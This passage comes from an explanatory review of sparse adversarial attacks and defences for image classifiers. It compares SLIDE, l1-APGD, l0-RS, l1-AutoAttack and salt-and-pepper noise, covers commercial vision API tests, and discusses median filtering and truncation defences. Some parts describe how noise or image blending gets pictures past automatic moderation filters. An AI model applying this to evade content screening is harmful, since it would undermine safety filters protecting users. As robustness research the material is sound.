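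*HOLE* (2025), a work on interpreting neural networks, applies salt-and-pepper noise to CIFAR-10 images at a density of 10%. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 10.0%, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes. At CIFAR-10's original resolution, noise of that density far exceeds the usual l1 radius, so the drop gives very little information about robustness within that radius.

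## Comparisons with attacks that choose which pixels to change

Attacks stronger than salt-and-pepper noise use the model's gradients or scores to decide which pixels to change. On CIFAR-10, they find errors within the usual l1 radius on hundreds of test images where even the Pointwise Attack fails.

### Why plain l1 descent is slow, and SLIDE

At each step, PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step length. This step changes every value if its length is measured in the l-infinity norm, but only the value with the largest gradient if it is measured in the l1 norm. Without the box constraint, the best l1 attack on a linear model also changes only one value.

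With a gradient of (0.5, −0.4, 0.1), an l1 step changes only the first value, although the second is almost as useful. Ten such steps can change at most 10 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, and each needs a new gradient. Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE to change many values at once:

1. Compute the gradient, ignoring any value that is already black or white and that the gradient would push further out of range.
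2. Select the values with the largest gradients, typically the top 1%, or 31 values on CIFAR-10.
3. Move them all by the same amount, each in its harmful direction.
4. Return the perturbation to the l1 ball.

At radius 12, Croce and Hein use a total step of 3.06, so each of the 31 values moves by about 0.1.

SLIDE's share of values is set by hand, and a poor choice makes a model look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein tried five shares from 0.1% to 10% on twelve CIFAR-10 models. On one l2-trained model, SLIDE left 35.1% accuracy with the default of 1% but 67.4% with 10%. The default worked best on eight models, 3% on three, and 0.1% on one.

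### l1-APGD

Croce and Hein's l1-APGD takes the same kind of step as SLIDE but sets the number of values and the step size itself. It also corrects the last step of the procedure above. Earlier attacks first returned the perturbation to the l1 ball and then clipped every pixel to between 0 and 1. Clipping throws away part of the budget, as in this example with two pixels and an l1 budget of 0.8:

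| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | – |
| Proposed change | +1.0 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| After l1 projection | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| After clipping | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Exact projection | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 |

The l1 projection subtracts 0.5 from both changes to bring the total down to 0.8. But the first pixel has room for only 0.2, so clipping leaves 0.3 of the budget unused. The exact projection also subtracts the same amount from every change, but it accounts for the cap on each pixel when choosing that amount. In this example it subtracts 0.2, which makes the total after capping equal the budget.

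The exact projection takes about as long to compute as the ordinary one. In Croce and Hein's simulations, clipping left perturbations far inside the l1 ball when a step changed fewer than 50 values, as SLIDE's steps do by default. Large parts of the allowed set were therefore hard for SLIDE to reach.

l1-APGD starts by changing 20% of the image's values per step, or 614 on CIFAR-10, so that it explores widely. After every 4% of its iterations, it resets this number to two thirds of the number of values changed in its best perturbation so far. If the number has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the search has probably settled, so l1-APGD divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the radius. Otherwise it returns to the full step size and restarts from the best perturbation. Towards the end, the steps change around 24 values at radius 12, close to the number that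 is best for a linear model.

The usual version also shrinks the radius during the attack. To attack at radius 12, it runs 30% of its iterations at radius 36, 30% at 24 and the last 40% at 12. The most damaging perturbations probably lie on edges and corners of the allowed set, which take many steps to reach from within it. A larger ball contains these points in its interior, where the attack can approach them more directly.

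In tests on two models, l1-APGD with 25 steps, even without the larger radii, was a stronger attack than either SLIDE or the l1 PGD of Maini and colleagues with 100 steps.

But l1-APGD also misses errors. Shirian and colleagues ran it on an undefended ImageNet transformer at l1 radius 20, and it fooled the model on 63.5% of the correctly classified images. When they also capped the change to each value at 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75%. Any change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed errors on at least 15% of the images. On an undefended ResNet-50, running the uncapped attack five times instead of once raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%.

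### Random searches that use scores

Some attacks do not use gradients but need the model's score for each class. The attacker can use the scores to see whether a change helped, even if the label stayed the same. Repeated salt-and-pepper noise ignores this information and draws new noise independently each time.

The l0-RS attack of Croce and colleagues shows how much the information is worth, because it begins with something very close to salt-and-pepper noise:

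1. Choose k pixels at random and set each colour channel of each pixel to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Swap some of these pixels for new ones, again with random extreme colours.
3. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the swap if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on, until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

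Croce and colleagues analyse this search, with one value swapped at a time, for a linear model with black-and-white inputs. Their formula applies to the earlier toy model with 3,072 independent Gaussian weights, in which the 12 most harmful flips raise the loss by about 35 and the best of 1,000 random draws raises it by about 11. For this model, the formula gives an average of about 1,240 queries to find 12 flips that all rank among the 100 most harmful. Twelve such flips raise the loss by roughly 27. Fewer than one random draw in 10¹⁸ would take all 12 flips from those 100.

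The attack is also effective on real networks. On an undefended ImageNet network (VGG), it succeeded on every image when it could change 150 of the 50,176 pixels. The median was 25 queries, so for half of the images it was enough to give those pixels random colours and then try at most about two dozen improvements. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, it fooled the same network on 98.2% of images, compared with 87.0% for the gradient-based PGD₀. The same attack later lowered the scores of the ABS models on MNIST.

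Croce and Hein's l1-Square Attack applies the same principle to the l1 norm. It tries changes to random square patches, keeps those that reduce the margin, and shrinks the patches over time. It triples each candidate perturbation before projecting it onto the allowed set, which makes the result sparser and the attack stronger. Its standard budget is 5,000 queries per image.

### l1-AutoAttack and the comparison on CIFAR-10

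Croce and Hein combined four attacks into l1-AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for individual models:

- l1-APGD on the ordinary training loss, with five runs of 100 steps;
- l1-APGD on a loss based on differences between class scores, with the same budget;
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, with nine restarts of 100 steps;
- l1-Square, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein tested twelve CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images at l1 radius 12. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of the models. The l1-APGD column is for a single run of 100 steps.

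| Model | No attack | Pointwise | l1-Square | l1-APGD | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-trained (Engstrom et al.) | 88.7 | 57.6 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| l2-trained (Engstrom et al.) | 91.5 | 71.7 | 52.7 | 30.2 | 26.9 |
| MSD, trained on three norms | 82.1 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 49.7 | 46.5 |
| l1-trained with l1-APGD | 87.1 | 79.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Gradient-masked (Xiao et al.) | 79.4 | 36.2 | 20.2 | 41.4 | 16.9 |

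Under the Pointwise Attack alone, the l-infinity-trained model looks moderately robust, with 57.6% accuracy. Under l1-AutoAttack its accuracy is 4.9%, so for at least 527 of the 1,000 images, the Pointwise Attack failed to find an error that existed within the radius. Finding most of these errors doesn't require a large ensemble, since one short run of l1-APGD lowered accuracy to 8.0%.

The Pointwise Attack also makes the models look more similar in robustness than they are. Excluding the gradient-masked model, accuracy ranges from 54.9% to 79.7% under the Pointwise Attack and from 4.9% to 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack. One l2-trained model even scores slightly higher than MSD under the Pointwise Attack (73.2% against 72.7%), though it scores much lower under l1-AutoAttack (31.0% against 46.5%). It ranks higher under the Pointwise Attack partly because its clean accuracy is 9 points higher, and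 a weak attack preserves much of such a lead.

Croce and Hein did not include plain salt-and-pepper noise in their comparison. It would probably have done worse than the Pointwise Attack, as it did on Maini and colleagues' l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model.

To check l1-AutoAttack, Croce and Hein combined the results of five attacks outside the ensemble, including SLIDE, EAD and the Pointwise Attack, with more than twice its total budget. The robust accuracy under this combination was at most 0.7 points lower than under l1-AutoAttack on any model. The l1-AutoAttack figures are therefore much harder to improve on than those of any single attack.

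### When gradients mislead

Croce and Hein compared eight attacks on twelve models at the smaller budget, and the Pointwise Attack was the weakest on eleven of the models. It beat every gradient-based attack except SLIDE on the twelfth, a model by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the model's output jump as the input changes and makes its gradients unreliable. FAB, a gradient-based attack, left 78.9% accuracy, almost the same as without an attack. ALMA and B&B, also gradient-based, left 74.5% and 72.6%, and the l1-Square Attack left 20.2%.

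This reversal is the sign of gradient masking that Carlini and colleagues describe. The gradients still carried some information, since ten restarts lowered SLIDE's score from 33.3% to 22.5%. The full ensemble also did better than l1-Square alone, so its gradient-based attacks must have found errors on at least 33 images that l1-Square missed.

### Sparse attacks since 2024

Newer attacks mostly target l0, where gradient methods face an extra difficulty. The number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation,

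Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive constant. If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. Gradient descent can then push small changes towards zero while keeping the image misclassified. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses another smoothed count, which can apply to single values, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

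Sparse PGD (sPGD) limits its changes to a fixed number of pixels, k. As *SegPAR* (2026) describes it, the attack splits the perturbation into the sizes of the changes and a mask of their locations. It gives each location a continuous value that gradients can adjust, and keeps the k locations with the highest values.

The attack in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dense l-infinity perturbation and removes most of it. In the paper's opening example, an ImageNet picture of a panda, it needs to change 4 of 150,528 values, while an earlier sparse attack changes 425. The example shows how far a sparse attack can be from the minimum, though one picture chosen as an illustration can't establish a typical ratio.

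The current standard for l0 evaluation is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two versions of sPGD and then l0-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offers a single replacement called GRS (gradient-guided random search). Like l0-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if it improves the attack's loss. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to add and remove, and whether each colour channel of a new pixel should be 0 or 1. The loss check is the most important part of the method. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 models was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher.

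The table below gives robust accuracy in percent for four of the CIFAR-10 models when the attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Each attack had 10,000 steps or queries, and the sPGD column gives the result from the better of its two versions.

| Model | σ-zero | sPGD | l0-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-trained WideResNet (Wang et al.) | 18.8 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
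| l-infinity-trained XCiT | 28.3 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| l2-trained WideResNet (Rebuffi et al.) | 35.4 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| l0-trained ResNet (sAT) | 78.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |

The first three models come from RobustBench. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all nine RobustBench models tested to between 4.7% and 13.7%, so strong l-infinity or l2 robustness gives little protection against changes to 2% of the pixels.

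The l0-trained model, which was trained on sPGD perturbations, resisted sPGD at test time but failed on many more images under l0-RS. Similarly, Maini and colleagues' l1-trained model resisted l1 PGD but failed under salt-and-pepper noise. Adding both versions of sPGD to l0-RS did not lower the l0-trained model's score any further.

These evaluations require a lot of computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, sparse-AutoAttack can require the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes per image, and GRS 30,000. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds, while the three parts of sparse-AutoAttack, each run on every image, took 527 to 699 seconds.

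### Benchmarks of the attacks themselves

*AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient-based attacks at a common budget of 2,000 queries. Some attacks work only at a fixed radius, so the benchmark divides their budget among runs at ten radii to find the smallest radius at which they succeed. Scionis and colleagues extend this approach to combinations of attacks. For each image, they record the smallest distance found by any attack in a large pool, then choose a set of attacks that comes close to those distances but needs less computation. The budgets are 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes.

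Their main addition to the l1 pool is a version of l1-APGD that searches for the smallest perturbation by shrinking the radius after a success and expanding it after a failure. They give each set of attacks a score of at most 100%, reached when its curve of accuracy against radius matches the pool's best. On 13 models not used to design the sets, the 12,000-pass set always scored at least as well as l1-AutoAttack, and the 4,000-pass set did so on eight. The margins were small because l1-AutoAttack already scored between 96.3% and 99.2%.

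For l0, the 12,000-pass set scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the same models, but there is no AutoAttack result for comparison. These scores should be read with care because they measure distance only from the best result in the pool, and every attack in the pool uses gradients. The set scored 98.2% on an l0-trained model that appears to be the same as the one in the table above. In that table, σ-zero, the main attack in the set, left more than twice as many images unbroken as l0-RS did. Scionis and colleagues gave σ-zero restarts and several target classes, which may have closed part of that gap. Still, a score near 100% can't rule out errors that all the gradient-based attacks miss.

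Current l-infinity-trained models are harder to attack in l1 than undefended ones. In tests by Shirian and colleagues at l1 radius 4, l1-APGD fooled an l-infinity-trained XCiT on 28.5% of the CIFAR-10 images that the model had classified correctly, compared with 96% for an undefended ResNet-18. The successful perturbations may also look less like salt-and-pepper noise. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that l1-APGD and an attack in a norm close to l1 both generally change more values on adversarially trained models.

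### What the noise test adds

The salt-and-pepper search takes little computation, but sometimes more than a gradient attack. With the defaults in Foolbox's first version, it makes at most 1,000 queries per image. A 100-step run of l1-APGD takes the equivalent of 300 forward passes, and Croce and Hein report about 27 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. That run is usually the better choice for an evaluator with access to gradients and limited computation. The salt-and-pepper search takes much less computation than the full l1-AutoAttack, which can need the equivalent of about 11,000 forward passes on an image that survives.

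The salt-and-pepper attack's more distinctive advantage is that it needs only the predicted label. It therefore works on models whose interface hides the scores, where l1-Square and l0-RS cannot run as designed, and on systems with non-differentiable steps. The number of queries also need not grow with image size. The Pointwise Attack, in contrast, has to test changed values one by one, and Croce and Hein left it out of their ImageNet tests because it does not scale.

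Salt-and-pepper noise is most useful as a check for gradient masking when the evaluator has run only a single gradient attack, as with Maini and colleagues' l1-trained model. It adds much less after l1-AutoAttack, which already includes a gradient-free search. Accuracy under that search was 8 to 30 points lower than under the Pointwise Attack on all twelve models, and the Pointwise Attack is itself a refinement of the noise. If the noise found errors within the radius on images that had survived l1-AutoAttack, this would suggest either a fault in the setup, such as mismatched pixel scaling, or a model that randomises its answers.

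## Evidence from random noise and deployed classifiers

Most experiments with salt-and-pepper noise test corruption robustness. They apply one random pattern to each image and do not search for the most harmful one. Such tests are easy to run on commercial services and very large image sets, but the noise usually changes far too many pixels to stay within the l1 radii used in attack tests.

### Google's Cloud Vision service in 2017

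Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) reported the best-known test of this kind in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. On 7 April 2017 they ran images through the demonstration website of Cloud Vision, a Google service that labels pictures, finds faces and reads text. They had no information about the model, its training data or the set of labels it could return.

Each image started with 5% noise, and the density rose by five percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. At 10% noise, for instance, the top label for a teapot became "Biology". On 100 ImageNet images, the labels changed completely at an average density of 14.25%, and by 35% the attack had succeeded on every image. On 40 photographs of faces, the service stopped detecting the face at an average density of 23.8%.

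This test is a single coarse sweep of the salt-and-pepper search, with steps of five percentage points and one random draw at each density. The average density was 14.25%, so the test used fewer than three noisy versions per photograph on average. Finer steps and repeated draws would probably have found errors at lower densities.

Hosseini and colleagues say the objects in the noisy images are easy to recognise, but they did not test this with human viewers. The figures are also for the service as it was more than nine years ago.

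### Four image-labelling services in 2019

*Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) tests services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on 100 pictures of cats. It counts an attack as successful if the top label is not "cat". With noise densities of 1% to 4%, it reports success on about half the images for Amazon's service and nearly all for the other three.

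These success rates probably overstate the effect of the noise. Microsoft's service labelled only 58 of the 100 clean cat images correctly, so up to 42 of its errors would have occurred without noise. The densities are also surprisingly low compared with the 14.25% from 2017. The looser definition of success may explain part of the difference, but a misplaced decimal point is also possible, because Goodman and Wei used densities exactly ten times as high, 10% to 40%, in their experiments with noise filters.

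*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes Google's service as having become more robust to perturbations over the previous few years, although rotating a picture could still change its labels. This improvement fits poorly with a service that fails at 4% noise.

### Corruption benchmarks

ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. Impulse noise is one of three noise types, alongside Gaussian and shot noise. To score a network on a corruption, they add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network whose score is therefore always 100. Lower is better:

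| Network | Error on clean images (%) | Impulse noise score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 95 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 91 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 83 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error fell by 45% on clean images but by only 17% under impulse noise. VGG-11 was much more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but no better under impulse noise.

In May 2021, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson applied the same 15 corruptions to 66,662 photographs and sent the corrupted images to face detection services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google (*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*). They counted an error when a service detected a different number of faces than in the clean photograph. Averaged over all corruptions, the error rate was at least 7% for every service on every dataset.

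Google's service handled the noise corruptions better than the other two, though it did worse than Microsoft's overall. Dooley and colleagues suggest that Google's service may remove noise before analysing the image, as Hosseini and colleagues had recommended four years earlier. Dooley and colleagues could not check this from outside the service.

An extended version, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), adds three academic face detectors. On one of its four datasets, noise was the hardest type of corruption for five of the six systems, and Google's was again the exception. These comparisons group impulse noise with Gaussian and shot noise, so they don't isolate the effect of black and white specks. They also don't show how the current versions of these services behave.

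### Training on one noise and testing on another

A network can learn to handle salt-and-pepper noise very well and still gain almost no robustness to similar-looking noise of another kind. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks of the ResNet-50 type on ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. One network trained on salt-and-pepper noise at densities of up to 95%, and another trained on uniform noise, which adds an independent random amount between −w and w to each pixel. Each network did well on the noise it had trained on and scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other.

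Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped networks classify images with a kind of noise they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on many distortions at once, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy on the omitted noise stayed at around 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

This matters for l1 robustness because a network can withstand one kind of change and fail on another of the same l1 size. Uniform noise changes each value by w/2 on average, and salt-and-pepper noise changes it by p/2, so if w equals p, their expected l1 sizes are equal apart from the effect of clipping. But uniform noise spreads the change over all the values, while salt-and-pepper noise concentrates it on a few. A network that handles only one of them is much like the models that overfitted to one l1 attack during adversarial training.

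Geirhos and colleagues converted the pictures to grey and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The lower contrast makes the noise stronger relative to the picture and may account for some of the errors, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of noise type.

They also tested people, who recognised objects under uniform noise much better than three standard networks did. They did not formally test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested similar performance. This somewhat supports the claim that people could still recognise the noisy pictures in the Cloud Vision test.

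### Recent tests

In 2026, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues measured how much noisy training data a ResNet-18 needs to resist salt-and-pepper noise on CIFAR-10. They tested noise densities of 5%, 10% and 20% and averaged ten training runs for each setting. A network trained only on clean images scored about 93% on clean test images but about 25% on test images with 20% noise density. When 10% to 20% of the training images contained the noise, accuracy on noisy test images rose to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92%.

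This is a large gain with very little downside. But the test noise had the same type and density as the training noise, and the results of Geirhos and colleagues give reason to doubt that the gain would extend to other noise.

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, seem to lose accuracy more gradually. Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, 2026) tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, at noise densities from 1% to 50%. They studied token pruning, which saves computation by discarding most of the tokens, the pieces into which the model divides an image. The table gives percentage scores on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions, with about a quarter of the tokens kept and the answers graded by another language model. FasterVLM is an existing pruning method, and ClustRS is the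 paper's own, which includes a denoising step.

| Model and pruning method | Clean | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, FasterVLM | 32.2 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ClustRS | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, FasterVLM | 29.3 | 30.5 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, ClustRS | 41.8 | 39.1 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

At 10% noise density, LLaVA-1.5 lost at most about two points. At 50%, the two models lost between a quarter and two fifths of their clean scores. Some scores rise slightly as the noise gets denser, so differences of a point or so are probably due to chance.

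On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, noise at 50% density lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy only from about 68% to between 65% and 66% with the same share of pieces kept. This small drop is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because a model can answer many of the questions without seeing the picture. Both models are also well behind today's best, and all of these scores were measured with pruning.

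### The noise compared with attack radii

The expected l1 size is half the density times the number of values in the image. The table compares several of the densities above with l1 radii from attack tests, namely 12 for CIFAR-10 and the 20 that Shirian and colleagues used on ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues don't give their image sizes, so the last row assumes 224 by 224 pixels, as used by Goodman and Wei.

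| Test | Density | Expected l1 size | Attack radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2026 | 5% | 77 | 12 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2026 | 20% | 307 | 12 | 26 |
| Four cloud services, 2019 | 1% | 753 | 20 | 38 |
| Four cloud services, 2019 | 4% | 3,011 | 20 | 151 |
| Cloud Vision, 2017 | 14.25% | 10,725 | 20 | 536 |

Even the mildest noise in the table is six times as large as the corresponding attack test allows. Noise within a radius of 20 on an ImageNet picture of this size would need a density of about 0.03%, which replaces around 40 of 150,528 values. The errors in these studies therefore don't show that a model fails within the usual l1 radius.

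### Why average accuracy is not robust accuracy

High average accuracy under random noise doesn't imply high robust accuracy either, because one draw per image reveals little about the worst allowed perturbation.

The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network shows how much accuracy under random noise can differ from robust accuracy. At 20% density, the noise has an expected l1 size of 307, the same as changing each of the 3,072 values by 0.1. An l1 threat model with that radius would therefore include every l-infinity perturbation up to 0.1, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. If the network's 91% were its robust accuracy at this radius, adding noise to a tenth of the training images would have achieved far more than adversarial training has at the much smaller radius of 12. The 91% is accuracy under random noise, and Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues make no claim about robustness to attacks.

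Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence can make a network more stable under ordinary disturbances even if it fails against an attacker. They tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, an l-infinity defence that other researchers had already broken. On sequences of images slightly altered by noise, blur and other common changes, its predictions flipped 41% less often than those of an ordinary network.

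### How realistic the threat is

Salt-and-pepper noise is worth taking seriously because almost anyone can add it with a few lines of code and no knowledge of the model. Hosseini and colleagues needed fewer than three noisy versions per ImageNet picture on average, while Goodman and Wei cite a query-based attack that averaged 104,342 queries. Larger searches are affordable too. Dooley and colleagues spent about $17,500 on roughly 15 million calls to the three face detection services, or about a tenth of a cent per call. At that price, a salt-and-pepper search with 1,000 queries would cost about a dollar per image.

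The noise is easy to see, but this matters less if the attacker only wants to get a picture past an automatic filter. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of inappropriate images, which viewers would still recognise. Goodman and Wei cite a study of explicit images in online promotions that evaded detection despite obvious distortions.

Salt-and-pepper noise is less convincing as a model of accidental faults because it is uncommon in real photographs. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a driverless car might misidentify objects in the rain, but they tested only impulse and Gaussian noise, neither of which resembles raindrops.

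The threat also seems limited. A human moderator would notice 14% noise at once, and Cloud Vision returned mostly the original labels when Hosseini and colleagues filtered their noisy images.

An attacker who can edit pixels usually also has better options than random noise. With access to the model's scores, a search such as l0-RS can fool a classifier by changing far fewer pixels. In 2017, Cloud Vision returned confidence scores only for the labels it listed, so an attacker could lose track of the correct label's score once that label dropped off the list.

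Even an attacker without scores can do better than noise. Goodman and Wei blended each cat picture with a background image, which also takes only a few lines of code. This fooled all four services on about 98% of the pictures, including Amazon's, which the noise had fooled on about half. Filtering and extra training data did little to stop it. The strongest blends kept only 10% to 20% of the original picture. Goodman and Wei judged a cat still visible at 20%, but these blends alter the picture much more than scattered specks do. Salt-and-pepper noise is therefore most useful to an attacker who has few queries and no scores, wants to keep most of the picture intact and faces a service that doesn't filter its inputs.

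## Tests of filters, training methods and guarantees against sparse changes

Filtering the input removes most random salt-and-pepper noise, but it protects far less against an attacker who takes the filter into account. Adversarial training gives more lasting protection if the training attack produces varied enough perturbations. A method called randomized ablation can prove that changing a handful of pixels won't change the label.

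### How a median filter removes specks

A 3-by-3 median filter sorts the values of a pixel and its eight neighbours and replaces the pixel with the fifth of the nine. Take a patch of mid-grey pixels with values between 0.39 and 0.44 and a median of 0.41. The table shows what the filter does to the centre of the patch after three kinds of damage:

| Damage | Nine values in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
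| 1 white | 0.39, 0.40, 0.40, 0.41, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 1 | 0.41 |
| 5 white | 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 white, 2 black | 0, 0, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 1, 1, 1 | 0.42 |

A single white pixel goes to the end of the list and has no effect on the result, whereas averaging the nine values would give 0.48. Five white pixels form a majority, so the filter turns the centre white even if it was grey. Five altered pixels do little harm if some are black and some are white, because the two colours sit at opposite ends of the list.

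Random noise rarely puts five specks of the same colour in one window. At 10% density, it turns about one in 20 black pixels white. After filtering, only about one in 30,000 pixels on a black background is white, excluding those at the edges of the image.

An attacker who chooses which pixels to change needs far fewer changes than random noise does. The filter shrinks a white block of 2 by 5 pixels on a black background to 2 by 3. The original block has an l1 size of 10, the usual radius on MNIST, while 10% noise has an expected l1 size of 39. A salt-and-pepper search would probably need very dense noise to fool a filtered classifier, so the distance it returned could greatly overstate the classifier's l1 robustness.

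The l1 threat model also allows faint changes to the whole image, which a median filter does not stop. For example, raising every pixel value by 1/255 raises every median by 1/255.

The filter also damages clean images. A white line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so the filter erases it. Filters designed for impulse noise, such as the one by Chan and colleagues, reduce this damage by identifying the pixels that look like noise and replacing only those.

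### Filters against sparse attacks

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested median filters against two gradient-based l0 attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and JSMA. JSMA repeatedly changes the pixels with the most influence on the output. They attacked 100 correctly classified images per dataset, filtered the results and counted how many the network then labelled correctly. The ranges below cover the different attacks and target classes, except on ImageNet, where they include only Carlini and Wagner's attack.

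| Dataset and filter | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, filter | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 by 3 | 0–40% | 59–82% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 by 2 | 0% | 76–88% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet, 2 by 2 | 0% | 85% | 69.7% | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed about 2% of the pixels, or 20 to 25 per image. The filter corrected most of the resulting errors but lowered clean accuracy by more than five percentage points. On ImageNet, a 3-by-3 filter lowered clean accuracy further, to 62.1%, and was slightly less effective against the attack.

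The attacker in these tests did not know about the filter. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit a filter used on its own, and propose a detector instead. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on filtered or simplified versions of it, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested an attacker who knew about the median filter. They treated the filter as part of the model and searched for images that the network would misclassify after filtering. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, and it needed no larger changes than it did without the filter. On MNIST, the average l2 size of the changes was 1.29 with a 3-by-3 filter and 1.38 without a filter. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.205 with a 2-by-2 filter and 0.214 without. A 5-by-5 filter on MNIST made the attack easier,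 lowering the average to 0.61.

This attack minimised l2 size, but its results also bear on l1 robustness. The l1 size of a CIFAR-10 perturbation is at most √3,072, or about 55.4, times its l2 size. The perturbations that beat the filter therefore had an average l1 size of at most 11.4, which is inside the usual radius of 12. The filter had protected this network against sparse attacks that didn't take the filter into account, but the network was still vulnerable to other changes within the l1 threat model. The results don't show how many pixels a sparse attacker would need to change, because the attack didn't minimise that number.

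Rounding the colours to fewer levels removes many small changes but few large ones. The median filter has the opposite strengths, so the two seem to complement each other. In tests by Xu and colleagues, rounding CIFAR-10 images to 16 levels per channel restored at most 10% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack. In tests by He and colleagues, their l2 attack needed changes more than four times as large when images were rounded to eight levels, but it still succeeded on every image. They also defeated the detector that combines rounding and filtering, and judged it not much stronger than rounding alone.

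Filters appear more effective in studies that focus on existing attacks. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and Smolka (2021), in *Defending against sparse adversarial attacks using impulsive noise reduction filters*, tested impulse-noise filters on images of German traffic signs. They report high robustness to sparse attacks without a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They call such filters universal because they don't depend on how an attack works, but an attacker could still design an attack to defeat the filter.

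*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) found that a median filter stops most salt-and-pepper attacks on commercial services that screen images for pornography, violence and political content. A Gaussian filter worked better against Gaussian noise, so a service would struggle to choose one filter for every attack.

### Truncation inside the classifier

A median filter drops the four highest and four lowest of nine values and keeps the middle one. Truncation, the l0 defence that Delgosha and colleagues analysed, similarly drops the highest and lowest terms from the weighted sums inside a classifier.

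Suppose five input values contribute 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.1 to the score of the correct class. The total is 0.9, and a positive total gives the right answer. If an attacker changes the first contribution to −3, the total falls to −2.4 and the answer is wrong. Truncation set for one altered value drops the lowest and highest contributions, −3 and 0.4. The other three add up to 0.2, so the answer is still right.

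Truncation also discards useful information when there is no attack, lowering the original total from 0.9 to 0.6. Like the median filter, it does not remove small changes to every value. The gradient is zero for every contribution it drops, which can make gradient-based attacks less effective, so an evaluator should also run gradient-free attacks.

### Training against several norms

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and it can cover more than one norm. Maini and colleagues compared three ways to train against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together. Two of them had appeared in earlier work by Tramèr and Boneh:

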